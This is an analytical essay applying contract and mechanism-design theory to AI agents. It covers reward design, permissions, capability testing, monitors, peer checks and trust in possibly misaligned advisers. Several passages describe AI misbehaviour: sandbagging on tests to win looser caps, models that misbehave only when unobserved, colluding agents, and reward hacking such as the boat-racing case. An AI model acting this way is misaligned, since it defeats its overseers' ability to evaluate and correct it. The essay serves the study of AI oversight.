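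The model's own aims, if it has any, don't directly affect this argument, because anything the model might do is part of the company's technology. But the company may misjudge how its model will behave, and the guarantee can then fail, as it does when a consultant misjudges the odds of success.

### A score used in training

Developers can train a model by scoring its responses and adjusting it so that high-scoring responses become more likely. They call the score a reward, although they transfer nothing to the model. The developer is the principal and the model is the agent, though more precisely the agent is the process that selects the model's policy. A policy is a rule that gives each possible response a probability. As Bergemann and colleagues note, rewards to AI agents can be free and unlimited in size.

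If training finds the policy with the highest average reward, E[r], and nothing else affects the result, then multiplying every reward by a positive number α and adding a constant k does not change which policy it finds. The average becomes αE[r] + k, which is highest for the same policy. A reward equal to half of output would therefore have the same effect as a reward equal to a hundredth of it. The principal keeps all the output in both cases, so α does not split it between principal and agent.

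The case for a linear reward holds up better. Suppose the agent in the running example is a model whose training ignores the cost of 16. If its reward is any fixed multiple of output, it will switch from work only to an action that produces at least 64 on average. If it instead receives a bonus only for an output of 100, which work produces 40 per cent of the time, it would prefer a gamble that produces 100 with probability 41 per cent and otherwise nothing. Average output would then fall from 64 to 41. The linear reward therefore guarantees the principal an average output of 64, compared with only 40 under the bonus.

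So the point about bends still holds, but calculating the best share has no purpose. The guarantee of 64 also requires that the reward measure the output the principal wants and that training find the best policy.

### Adding a penalty for change

Developers usually include a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy π₀, such as the model before this round of training. This helps to preserve the model's fluency and discourages reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure without doing what the measure was meant to track. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Training then maximises

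Σ π(y) [αr(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))],

where the sum runs over all responses y.

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. At the best policy, no small shift of this kind can improve the total. The derivative with respect to π(y), which is αr(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β, must therefore be the same for every response. Solving for the policy gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(αr(y)/β)/Z,

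where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant to every reward still changes nothing, because it changes Z by the same factor. The size of the reward now matters, but only through the ratio α/β. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. One has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of 0.1, and the other has a reward of 0. The odds of the rewarded answer start at 1 to 9, and training multiplies them by e^(α/β).

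| α/β | Probability of the rewarded answer | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 1.96 |

The penalty resembles the agent's cost in a contract, but a principal has to accept that cost and give up some output to overcome it. A developer sets the penalty herself and gives up no output when she raises α. If the reward always measured exactly what she wanted, she would have no reason to stop raising α/β. She stops because the reward is imperfect, and a model that pursues it too hard may score well with bad answers.

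### Choosing the reward as a leader

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, ask which reward a developer should choose if she knows the model will respond according to this formula. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which, as in a contract, a leader commits to a choice and a follower then makes its best response. Here the leader is whoever supplies the reward, and the follower is the language model.

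In their example, a user values a neutral answer to a political question at 2 and a left-leaning answer at 1, but the model gives the neutral answer only 10 per cent of the time. With β set to 1, if the leader uses the user's values as the rewards, the chance of a neutral answer rises to 23 per cent and the user gets 1.23 on average. If the leader instead exaggerates the user's preferences by setting rewards of 3 and 0, the chance rises to 69 per cent and the user's average to 1.69.

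To discourage reward hacking, Wang and colleagues keep all rewards between 0 and B, which also limits how far the policy can move from the reference. They prove that the best reward gives B to every response worth more than a threshold and 0 to every response worth less. Raising the reward for one response takes probability from all the others in proportion to how likely they are. This helps the user only if that response is worth more than the current average, so the threshold equals the final policy's average value.

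Suppose that a model's responses are worth 0, 60 or 100, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If B/β is 1, the leader should give a reward of B to responses worth 60 or 100, which raises the average value from 38 to 55.6. If B/β is 3, she should reward only responses worth 100, which raises the average to 87.1. In that case, a reward proportional to value, with the same maximum, would raise the average to only 80.6.

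A bonus for the best result therefore beats a linear reward, contrary to Carroll's theorem. Unlike Carroll's principal, the leader here knows exactly how the agent will respond to any reward, so the agent can't use an unknown action to exploit the jump in reward at the threshold. Her confidence depends on the formula and on her estimates of what each response is worth.

Wang and colleagues found the sharp threshold too sensitive in practice and replaced it with a smooth curve. They tested the resulting reward on two models of about 8 billion parameters, using it to steer the models' choice of words without retraining them. It had the highest average score in all four of their main comparisons. In one, it scored 3.40, compared with 3.26 for the same steering method with the original reward and 2.95 for the unsteered model. GPT-4 judged the responses at least as good as those from rival methods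 about two thirds of the time, but this includes ties, so it is weaker evidence than it may appear.

Wang and colleagues compare the limits on their reward to limited liability, but the analogy seems weak. Limited liability matters in a contract because it stops the principal from charging the agent. In training, a lower limit of 0 makes no difference, since shifting the rewards to between −B and 0 would produce the same policy. Only the size of the range matters, and it is limited to prevent reward hacking, not to protect the agent from losses.

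### Permissions

A user who lets an AI system read her files but not send emails is also setting a reward schedule. Bergemann and colleagues describe permissions in the same notation as other rewards by giving every forbidden action a reward of minus infinity. The AI system is the agent, and it picks the allowed action it likes best. The user may not know which action that is.

Limited liability rules out unlimited fines, but it allows a reward of minus infinity for an action that software blocks, because the agent never incurs the penalty. The worst the user can do is forbid every action except doing nothing, so the agent's payoff can't fall below what it gets from doing nothing.

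Blocking an action can be much more powerful than rewarding an alternative. In the two-answer example, forbidding the unrewarded answer raises the probability of the other from 0.1 to 1, which no finite reward could achieve. But permissions alone give the agent no reason to prefer one allowed action to another. If the principal in the running example allows both work and idling, an agent that dislikes work will idle, and forbidding idling won't help if the agent can always fail to act.

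Most of the fixed-share argument therefore fails for permissions. An extra option still cannot hurt the agent, but it can hurt the principal, because the agent's payoff no longer rises with output. The principal is guaranteed only the output of the worst allowed action that the agent might prefer.

Permissions can also remove unknown actions, which a share cannot do. A user who lists what is allowed, rather than what is forbidden, also blocks actions she has not thought of. If the principal could restrict the agent to work and idling and also pay it, she could safely offer a quarter of output and keep 48, instead of a guaranteed 16. Real permissions are rarely this precise. Permission to send emails covers both a helpful reply and a message that leaks a password, so the actions a user allows can still include ones she does not know about.

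Granting an agent a permission can cost no money, but the user bears the risk of what the agent does with it. A user who withholds the permission loses whatever good the agent would have done with it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) assumes that the risk of an incident rises with the square of an agent's level of authority, so raising the level from 1 to 4 makes an incident 16 times as likely.

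Su treats permissions, computing time, memory and access to larger models as a form of compensation for AI agents that work for the same user over long periods. On this view, they count as incentives only if they depend on verified results and the agent takes them into account when it acts, so a permission that a user sets once and never changes is not an incentive.

Rewarding an AI system with extra resources can be expensive. In an experiment with two models and 60 tasks, Su found that a policy for allocating resources raised the success rate on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 per cent, at 4.8 times the cost. This shows that extra resources help a model complete difficult tasks, but not that a model will work harder to earn them.

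## The case for schedules that depend on what an AI reveals

Developers usually test a model before deciding what to let it do. If its permissions depend on the results, the reward schedule depends on what the agent reveals about itself, and the agent may have a reason to mislead its testers. Bergemann and colleagues designed their framework for this situation. They ask which behaviour a principal can bring about when the agent knows its own type and the principal does not.

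### Honesty and obedience

The agent's type is t = (A, u, h, π), where A is the set of actions it can take, u is its payoffs, h is its belief about the state of the world, and π is the source of its later signal. A and π make up the agent's capability, while u determines how far its aims match the principal's. The principal has a prior over types and a complete list of the actions that any agent might have, but she doesn't know which of them this agent has.

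An agent can hide a capability but cannot fake one. For example, an agent that can find security flaws in software can deliberately fail a test of that skill, but one without the skill cannot pass. An agent can therefore imitate any type whose actions and information are no better than its own, but not a more capable type. Preferences can't be tested this way, because when two agents are equally capable, the one that wants the wrong thing can claim to want the right thing.

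The agent first reports a type. The mechanism then provides a plan that recommends an action for each signal the agent might receive. The agent gets its signal, acts, and receives its payoff plus a reward that depends on its report, its action and the state, if the principal can observe the state.

The principal needs the agent to report honestly and then obey, and deterring lying and disobedience separately isn't enough. Suppose an agent gets 1 if it is honest and obedient, 0 if it only lies or only disobeys, and 2 if it does both. It will lie and then disobey. For example, an AI system might deliberately fail a test to get lighter supervision, then take an action that heavier supervision would have blocked.

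She could use any combination of tests, interviews and negotiations, but Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle that lets her ignore most of this variety. If some mechanism produces a pattern of behaviour in equilibrium, so does a direct mechanism, in which the agent reports its true type and follows the recommended plan. To see why, imagine a machine that plays the agent's part in the original mechanism. The agent tells the machine its type, and the machine sends the messages that type would have sent and recommends the actions it would have taken. If the agent gained by lying to the machine, it could have made the same gain in the original mechanism by sending the messages of the type it claimed to be. It could have sent them because an agent that can pass for a type can do anything that type does in a test.

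The principle simplifies the mathematics, but it doesn't mean that developers can discover a model's aims by asking. A report here is any behaviour that the principal can respond to before the agent acts, such as a test score, a request for approval or a record from a trial period. A report can be false without a plan to deceive. If a developer retrains every model she catches misbehaving, the models that misbehave only when nobody is looking will survive.

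### Which behaviour rewards can produce

Suppose the principal knows the agent's type and can reward it only for its action. She wants it to take action a(s) after signal s. Let U(a, s) be what the agent expects from action a after signal s, before any reward. Some reward schedule makes it obey if and only if every cycle of signals s₁, s₂, …, s_K, returning to s₁, satisfies

Σₖ [U(a(sₖ), sₖ) − U(a(sₖ₊₁), sₖ)] ≥ 0.

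This obedience condition compares following the plan with a swap, in which the agent responds to each signal with the action meant for the next signal in the cycle. The swap uses each action exactly once, so it brings the same total reward as following the plan. An agent that prefers the swap without rewards will therefore still prefer it when rewards are added.

For example, suppose the state is 0 or 1, the agent can see it, and the principal wants an action that matches it. An agent with a bias of 0.3 loses (a − θ − 0.3)², where a is the action and θ is the state. If it obeys by matching the state, it loses 0.09 in each state, or 0.18 in total. If it swaps the two actions, it loses 0.49 + 1.69 = 2.18, so a suitable reward can make it obey. But an agent that wants the action to be the opposite of the state would lose 2 in total by obeying and nothing by swapping. No reward based on the action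 alone can make this agent obey, so the principal would have to observe the state and pay the agent for matching it.

The other condition concerns honesty. Let G(t, t′) be the most that type t can expect from the rewards meant for type t′, given that it will choose whichever actions suit it best. For every cycle of types in which each type can pass for the next,

Σₖ [G(tₖ, tₖ) − G(tₖ, tₖ₊₁)] ≥ 0.

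The principal can add a fixed bonus to any report, but these bonuses cancel out around a cycle, just as the rewards for actions did. Bergemann and colleagues prove that rewards that ignore the state can produce a given pattern of behaviour if and only if two requirements are met. The obedience condition must hold for every type, and at least one set of rewards that secures obedience must also meet the honesty condition.

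Honesty is much easier to achieve when imitation is one-sided. A cycle has to return to its starting point, so all the types in it must be able to pass for one another. If every type has a different level of capability, no such cycle exists. The principal can then pay a bonus for each higher score that is large enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain by holding back, and less capable agents cannot collect it.

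### Failing a test on purpose

A developer who sets permissions may not be able to offer such a bonus. Bergemann and colleagues study this case with an agent whose capability c is the highest action it can take. The state θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the agent sees it. If the agent takes action a, the principal loses (a − θ)² and the agent loses (a − θ − b)². The principal caps the agent's action after seeing its test score. This cap could represent a spending limit.

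For a known type, the best cap is 1 − b, or c if that is lower. Raising the cap reduces how far the action falls short when the state is high but gives the agent more room to overshoot, and these effects balance at 1 − b.

Suppose there are two equally likely types of agent. One has capability 0.6 and bias 0.1, so it should get a cap of 0.6. The other has capability 1 and bias 0.5, so it should get a cap of 0.5. If the principal sets these caps based on the test, the more capable agent can get the looser cap by underperforming, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Doing so would reduce its average loss from 0.33 to 0.24.

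The principal can prevent it only if higher scores never bring tighter caps. Her best option here is to give both types a cap of 0.6, which she could have done without a test. Her average loss is then 0.057, compared with 0.055 if she knew the type. If nine agents in ten were the more capable type, she would lower the common cap to 0.52, but the test would still not help.

If we swap the two biases, the less capable type has a bias of 0.5 and merits a cap of 0.5, while the more capable type has a bias of 0.1 and merits a cap of 0.9. The more capable agent has no reason to hold back, and the less capable agent can't earn the looser cap. The principal therefore does as well as if she knew the agent's type.

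Bergemann and colleagues generalize these examples by showing that evaluation achieves the full-information payoff if and only if the smaller of c and 1 − b never falls as capability rises. This condition always holds if bias never rises with capability. If bias never falls with capability, the best schedule based on evaluation does no better than the best common cap. If agents of middling capability are the most biased, the best schedule gives some of them the same cap and gives a looser one to the most capable agents, who can prove that they are not in the middle.

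In the example where the more capable agent benefits from sandbagging, it gains only 0.09. The honesty condition implies that a bonus of 0.1 for the full score would make the separate caps work again, provided that the agent values the bonus as it values its other payoffs. The failure therefore comes from using caps alone, not from hidden capability itself. A developer who can only grant permissions would need to find one that the agent values and that does not harm her.

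The good results depend more on what the principal knows about bias. In this model, she tests the agent's capability and infers its alignment from a known relationship between the two. If bias could be anything at each level of capability, she could infer nothing about the agent's alignment from a high score. Bergemann and colleagues also consider agents that have the same capability and can each claim any bias. If no bias is too large, the principal does as well with a single cap of 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias as with any menu of permission sets. With biases of 0.1 and 0.5 equally likely, the cap is 0.64 and her average loss is 0.057, compared with 0.046 if she knew the bias.

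Research that reveals an agent's bias would therefore provide something valuable that a menu can't. But Bergemann and colleagues find that greater interpretability, which they measure by how little the principal's beliefs about bias vary, can raise her loss when average bias is more than half the best cap. They compare training methods that produce agents with the same average bias but more or less variation. A cap restrains the most biased agents and leaves the others free, so variation can be an advantage. Knowing more about a given agent still can't hurt the principal, since she could ignore what she learned.

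### A monitor that can see the bias

A principal who can't measure an agent's bias might ask another AI system to do it. In Bergemann and colleagues' oversight example, a strong actor sees the state and chooses the action. A weak monitor can't see the state or do the task, but it sees the actor's bias b, perhaps by reading the actor's written reasoning. The monitor has its own bias, w, and wants the action to be θ + w.

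The human principal can give the monitor three kinds of power. It may only approve or reject the actor, where rejection means a fixed action of ½. It may choose which actions to permit. Or it may set any reward for actions that it likes, in which case it will choose

r(a) = −2(b − w)a.

The actor then maximises −(a − θ − b)² − 2(b − w)a. Setting the derivative to zero gives a − θ − b = −(b − w), so a = θ + w, which is what the monitor wants. If w is 0.1, the monitor charges the actor 0.4 per unit of action when b is 0.3 and pays the actor 0.2 per unit when b is 0.

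The table gives the human's average losses when w is 0.1.

| What the monitor controls | Loss if the actor's bias is 0 | Loss if the actor's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or rejection | 0 | 0.09 |
| Permitted actions | 0.0027 | 0.063 |
| Rewards | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The monitor always prefers more power, but the human may not. An unbiased actor does exactly what the human wants if the monitor leaves it alone, but a monitor that controls permissions forbids actions below 0.2, and one that controls rewards passes on its entire bias. The human would rather reject the biased actor and lose 0.083, but the monitor approves it because the actor's bias is closer to its own. By the figures in the table, the human should let the monitor only approve or reject the actor if the chance of a biased actor is below about 9 per cent, control permissions if it is between about 9 and 12 per cent, and control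 rewards if it is higher.

The monitor's reward is affine in the action, but it serves a different purpose from a share of output. Carroll's principal pays for results and chooses a share without knowing everything the agent can do. The monitor pays or charges for the action itself, at a rate whose size and sign depend on a diagnosis of one particular agent. An affine reward works here because the agent's loss is quadratic, so a constant bias pushes the agent by the same amount at every action and a constant rate can cancel it.

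This makes the correction exact but fragile. Suppose the monitor is unbiased and the actor has a bias of 0.3, so the monitor charges 0.6 per unit. If the actor cares twice as much about reaching its target, so that it loses 2(a − θ − 0.3)², the charge removes only half of the bias. The monitor would have to know both the actor's target and how strongly the actor prefers it. A share of output doesn't require this measurement, but it gives the principal a guaranteed minimum rather than everything she wants.

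### Giving the monitor a reason to be honest

The human can get the action she wants from a biased monitor without knowing its exact bias, as long as she knows an upper bound on the size of that bias (Bergemann and colleagues, Proposition 10). She writes a menu with one reward schedule for each bias the actor might have, and the monitor picks a schedule after seeing the actor.

Suppose the bound is 0.1. If the monitor reports that the actor's bias is b′, the actor pays 2b′ per unit of action. The actor may choose only an action from 0 to 1 or one of two extreme actions, 1.8 and −0.8, which come with an extra reward of 0.64.

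The charge leaves the actor with a bias of b − b′, so it aims for θ + b − b′. An action 0.8 away from this target lowers its payoff by 0.8² = 0.64, the same amount as the extra reward. The actor therefore takes the action 1.8 only when its target is above 1, and −0.8 only when its target is below 0. After an honest report, the target is θ, which is always between 0 and 1, so the actor does what the human wants.

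If the actor's bias is 0.3 and the monitor's is 0.1, the monitor would like to report 0.2 so that the actor aims for θ + 0.1. But in the highest tenth of states the actor would jump to 1.8, which would raise the monitor's average loss to 0.056, compared with 0.01 if it told the truth. Bergemann and colleagues prove that if the actions are extreme enough, honesty is the monitor's only best choice for any bias within the bound. For a bound of 0.1, an upper extreme above about 1.56 is enough.

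Carroll's result that menus don't raise the guarantee doesn't apply here, because the principal pays nothing for the rewards and knows the exact form of everyone's preferences, and a third party makes the choice.

The menu protects the human against a biased monitor but not against a mistaken one. If the monitor sincerely believes the actor's bias is 0.25 when it is 0.3, the actor chooses the action 1.8 in a twentieth of states and the human loses 0.036 on average. If she had let the monitor set any reward, she would have lost 0.023 with the same mistake. To rely on the threat of an extreme action, she also has to permit that action, which would be strange if she were using oversight to prevent disasters.

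### Agents that check one another

A principal without a monitor may be able to use what agents know about each other. In another example from Bergemann and colleagues, the state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each of two agents has a high or low type. If the state is 1, both are high. If it is 0, one is high and the other is low, and each agent is equally likely to be the high one. The principal wants both agents' actions to match the state, but the agents always prefer action 1.

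A high type thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent is high, while a low type is certain of it. The mechanism scores each agent by how well the belief of its reported type predicts the other agent's report. If the other agent is honest, telling the truth raises either type's expected score by 2/9. The mechanism then cancels the agents' preference for action 1 and forbids any action except the one the reports call for. This kind of peer scoring can produce any behaviour the agents can carry out, as long as different types hold different beliefs about the other agents and the principal can make the scores as large as necessary.

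But honesty is only one of the equilibria. Suppose the first agent always reports low and the second always reports high. The first agent scores 1, and would score 7/9 if it reported high. The second scores 1/9, and would score −1 if it reported low. Neither gains by changing its report, so both always take action 0 and the principal gets what she wants only half the time. Bergemann and colleagues look for mechanisms in which the desired behaviour is one equilibrium, and they leave ruling out other equilibria, including collusive ones, to future work.

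Like the auction in which bidders bet on whether their reports would match, peer scoring also has the weakness that the principal must know what each type believes about the others. Bergemann and colleagues therefore treat peer scoring as a benchmark and note that some principals will want mechanisms that rely less on such details.

Competition between agents can reduce the principal's loss without reports. Suppose two agents have equal and opposite biases of unknown size, and each receives a penalty of 4.5 times the squared difference between their actions. If their biases are 0.3 and −0.3, they choose θ + 0.03 and θ − 0.03, and the principal's combined loss falls from 0.18 to 0.0018. A larger penalty would bring the loss closer to zero. The same paper proves a more general result, giving rewards with a single equilibrium whenever each agent's bias is a known, decreasing function of the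 other's. But if both agents have a bias of 0.3, they will both choose θ + 0.3, incur no penalty and leave the principal with the full loss of 0.18.

### An AI that may be working against its user

All these mechanisms assume that the principal can predict how the agent responds to rewards. If she doubts this, she can instead limit how much the AI system affects her decisions. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a decision-maker who chooses what information to give an AI system without knowing whether it wants to help or harm her.

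In their example, a hospital knows that a risky treatment will work for 40 per cent of patients. It gains 1 for each patient it treats correctly and loses 1 for each patient it treats needlessly. The AI system studies an extra attribute that 40 per cent of patients have, and reports how it relates to the need for treatment. The hospital can check only that the report is consistent with the treatment working for 40 per cent of patients overall.

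At best, the attribute identifies exactly the patients who need treatment and the system reports this, so the hospital earns 0.4 per patient. At worst, the attribute is just as informative, but the system reports that none of the patients with it need treatment and that two thirds of the rest do. This report passes the check because two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent. The hospital then treats everyone without the attribute, none of whom need treatment, and loses 0.6 per patient.

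The hospital can reduce the danger by supplying an attribute that fewer patients have. If slightly under 20 per cent have it, the system can no longer justify treating everyone else, because at least half of them would have to need treatment, which is more patients than are known to need it. The best and worst results are then about 0.2 and −0.2. A hospital that puts a weight of less than one third on the worst case should supply the attribute that 40 per cent of patients have. Between one third and one half, it should supply the rarer attribute, and above one half it should supply nothing. When fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, the best policy switches directly from full trust to none at a weight of one half.

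The best case assumes that the attribute is perfectly informative as well as that the AI system is aligned, so this weight is not simply the probability of misalignment, though Fudenberg and Liang offer that as one interpretation. If the attribute might be useless, an aligned system may have nothing to offer while a misaligned one can still do harm, so the hospital should want better than even odds of alignment before relying on the system.

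Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, take the AI system's information as given and ask how its user should respond to its advice. The system truthfully reports what it believes with a known probability. Otherwise it may say anything, and the user plans for the worst case.

Suppose a user thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and her loss is the square of the error in her final estimate. The adviser knows the answer and has an 80 per cent chance of being truthful. Her worst-case average loss is 0.20 if she fully believes its reports and 0.25 if she ignores them. It falls to 0.16, the lowest she can achieve, if she treats "certainly true" as an 80 per cent chance that the claim is true and "certainly false" as a 20 per cent chance.

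Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best policy always has this form. The user has a trust region, a set of reported beliefs that she accepts unchanged, and she replaces any more extreme report with a point on the region's boundary. In the example, the region runs from 20 to 80 per cent. It would grow if the adviser were more likely to be truthful. If that chance were one half or less, the region would shrink to her original belief, so she would ignore the advice.

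The principal doesn't have to commit to this policy in advance. If the misaligned adviser always lies, a report of "certainly true" implies an 80 per cent chance, so she has no reason to change her response after hearing it. But the best lottery over contracts requires her to keep whichever contract is drawn, even though she may want to replace it.

With more than two possible answers, advice can be useful even when the adviser is probably misaligned. Suppose there are ten equally likely answers and the adviser names one. When it lies, its best strategy is to spread its lies evenly over the nine wrong answers. If it is truthful more than 10 per cent of the time, the answer it names is still more likely than any other. Dworczak and Smolin find that the threshold for useful advice can be as low as one divided by the number of possible states (here, answers).

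These policies would protect a user from an AI system that ignores rewards, but they get less out of a system that responds to rewards. The menu in Proposition 10 gives the human everything she wants from an actor she knows is biased. A principal choosing between the approaches has to decide whether she can better estimate the probability that the system is aligned or how its behaviour changes with its rewards. Both look difficult to estimate for current AI systems, but a mistake about the probability seems less dangerous because the user has already limited how far any advice can move her.

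She may also be able to delegate some decisions without either safeguard. In the quadratic model, a principal who can't see the state loses 0.083 with the best fixed action, so she does better by giving full freedom to an agent whose bias is below about 0.29. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that delegating every kind of problem to an AI system with different values requires nearly perfect alignment. But delegating a particular kind of problem can be reasonable with moderate misalignment if the system is accurate enough or can do enough things its user can't.

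### What the principal must know and promise

In the framework of Bergemann and colleagues, the principal commits to a schedule before she learns anything. In the first evaluation example, she gives both types a cap of 0.6, so the more capable agent has no reason to hide its capability. But once that agent passes the test, she knows its bias is 0.5 and will want to lower its cap to 0.5. If the agent expects this, it will underperform on the test. Developers often revise permissions and retrain models, so they may find it hard to keep a commitment like this.

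The framework is also static. A single action can in principle stand for everything an agent does over a long task, but this makes the set of actions enormous and leaves out the principal's chance to change the rewards along the way. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that a model of repeated interaction would need a more serious treatment of incentives and information.

Several of the best results also depend on rewards being free and unlimited in size. Peer scoring may need very large scores to outweigh what an agent gains by lying, and the menu for the monitor needs more extreme actions, with larger rewards, as the bound on the monitor's bias rises. A principal who rewards agents with money or computing time would have to account for how much of it these schedules use.

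*Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) studies a principal who knows the agent's preferences but not how likely each state is, and who plans for the worst case. In low states, where the two sides disagree little, the agent gets its preferred action. In the middle range, each report leads to its own lottery over actions, so the average action responds to the agent's information but stays below the one the agent wants. All high reports lead to the same lottery. Randomising helps this principal, as it does with contracts, but the principal still has to know exactly what the agent wants.

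Bergemann and colleagues suggest future work on robustness to uncertainty about what agents can do, in the spirit of Carroll. Their principal starts with a complete list of possible actions and uses tests to find out which ones the agent can take. An agent that can take an action missing from the list could pass every test honestly without revealing that action.

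## The case that the contract model does not fit AI agents

In Carroll's model, the principal does not know everything the agent can do, but she knows what she wants and sees how much of it she gets, so she can base the agent's pay on it. A sceptic can accept every theorem about robust contracts and still object that they leave out the usual problem with AI agents, which is that the principal sees only a measure of what she values. A developer who trains a coding model values working software but sees only test results, and a client may value good advice but see only a confident report. If the measure differs from what the principal values, a share of the measure may guarantee her nothing.

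### Paying for a faulty measure

Suppose the agent in the running example has a free action that makes measured output read 100 while true output is 0. Under the half share, this action earns the agent 50, whereas working nets it 16, so it fakes the reading. The principal pays 50 and gets nothing. Her payoff is −50, although the half share was supposed to guarantee her 16. (An agent that underperforms on a test makes its score too low. Here the agent makes the score too high.)

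Part of Carroll's argument still holds, since extra options cannot hurt the agent. But the principal's payoff no longer rises with the agent's pay. If the agent receives αm instead of αy, where m is the reading, the principal gets y − αm. When y is 0, she loses whatever the agent earns.

A different contract won't help. Whatever share α she offers, this agent costs her 100α. If it can fake every reading without effort, any contract that pays for some reading loses her money in the worst case, so the best she can do is pay nothing.

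Random errors in the measure do no harm if they average to zero, because both sides care only about averages. The principal is harmed when the agent can push the average reading above the true average. Suppose she knows that the agent can exaggerate by at most 10 on average. The worst agent for the half share then has a free action with an average reading just above 32 and a true average of about 22. She pays it 16 and keeps 6. Each unit of possible exaggeration lowers her guarantee by one unit, so the guarantee falls to zero if the agent can exaggerate by 16. She can therefore use an imperfect measure if she knows how far the agent can inflate it, but she can't learn that from any contract.

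### Actions that benefit the agent directly

Paying an agent a share of output also becomes less effective when the agent gains something from an action besides its pay. A company that answers a client's questions might sell her confidential data. A trained model might pursue a result that its training happened to favour.

Carroll's basic model rules out such private benefits by assuming that costs are never negative. To allow for them, Carroll lets an action's cost fall as low as −P, so that the agent can gain up to P by taking it. Carroll then adds P to every cost, which turns the problem back into the original one with higher costs. Work now counts as costing 16 + P, so the best share is √((16 + P)/64) and the guarantee is (8 − √(16 + P))².

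If P is 20, the half share guarantees the principal nothing, because work nets the agent 16 and a useless action might be worth 20 to it. The principal has to offer 75 per cent. Work then nets the agent 32, so it will choose an action with a private benefit of 20 only if that action also brings in at least 12 of pay. The action must then produce at least 16 on average, of which the principal keeps at least 4.

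| Largest private benefit | Best share | Guarantee | Principal's payoff if work and idle are the only actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 | 32 |
| 9 | 62.5% | 9 | 24 |
| 20 | 75% | 4 | 16 |
| 33 | 87.5% | 1 | 8 |
| 48 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee disappears when the agent's private benefit from the useless action reaches 48, because work is worth 48 after its cost. At that point, even an agent that received all the output would do no better by working. Theft reaches this limit exactly, since an agent that works as usual and keeps the 64 for itself nets 48 and delivers nothing. Carroll warns that the model does not suit situations where undesirable actions could bring very large private benefits, and gives the example of an agent that steals all the output.

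An agent can also do damage. Carroll sets the lowest possible output at zero, which suits a consultant whose work is at worst worthless to the client. But an AI agent with access to a company's files could delete them. Carroll notes that if output can fall below zero, the best contract pays a share of the amount by which output exceeds its minimum. Suppose the agent could cost the principal up to 36. The best contract then adds 36 to output and pays the agent 40 per cent of the total, so the agent earns 14.4 even if it does nothing. This contract guarantees the principal exactly zero, and if the agent could do any more damage, she would be better off not hiring it.

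Paying the agent half of output, and nothing when there is a loss, would be worse still for the principal. Under this limited liability, the agent would share her gains but not her losses, and an agent that can do harm can exploit that. It would accept a free gamble that produces 100 slightly more than 32 per cent of the time and otherwise loses 36. After paying the agent, the principal would lose about 8.5 on average.

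### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that even a careful principal will usually fail to avoid these problems by choosing a better measure. The paper starts from what economists call a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that sets the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Under such a contract the agent would always do what the principal wanted, but real contracts have gaps. For example, a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but neither side means it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

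When a developer trains an AI system, the reward function takes the place of the contract, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that it has gaps for reasons similar to those that leave gaps in contracts. Designers cannot think of every situation, and thinking of more takes time and money. They also leave out rewards that no known algorithm can learn from, as contracts leave out terms that no court could verify. Developers leave other gaps on purpose when they plan to revise the reward later, as people do in contracts they expect to renegotiate.

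Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system learned to circle a group of targets, collecting points without finishing the race. They conclude that errors of this kind are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

The designer of an AI agent knows less than the principal in Carroll's model, because she cannot fully describe the output she wants. If she rewards the agent with a share of what she can describe, the reward still depends on a faulty measure of that output.

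Contracts between people have the same gaps but mostly work anyway. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield credit law and custom, which supply the missing terms. A court would know that rotten peas don't count, and so would a decent supplier. A reward function by itself supplies no such terms, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way.

One reason for optimism is that an AI system, unlike a human agent, gets its goal from its designer and so might have no conflict of interest with her. But the designer can only give the system the reward she wrote down. Wherever this differs from what she wants, the system can do well at her expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who also consider this argument, call such a system weakly strategic. A strongly strategic system could also rewrite its reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people, but the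 contract model's conflict of interest can arise without these abilities.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that AI researchers should study the best imperfect rewards, the way economists study the best incomplete contracts, so they are not rejecting contract theory. Their argument counts only against results that assume output is measured correctly, as Carroll's theorem does.

### Effort drifts to the measured task

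Economists had already studied contracts that measure only part of a job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Some teachers also cheated. In 1989, a school in South Carolina caught one trying to improve her own rating by giving pupils the answers to a statewide test.

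Suppose a unit of effort is worth 3 to the principal on a measured task and 1 on an unmeasured one. The agent puts some effort into both, but each extra unit on the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured one by half a unit. The principal therefore gains 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 from each extra unit on the measured task. If the agent is risk-neutral, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula sets the best rate of pay at this net gain. If the unmeasured task were worth 6 per unit, the best rate would be zero, and above 6 the principal should penalise measured results. If effort on one task made the other easier, she should pay more than 3.

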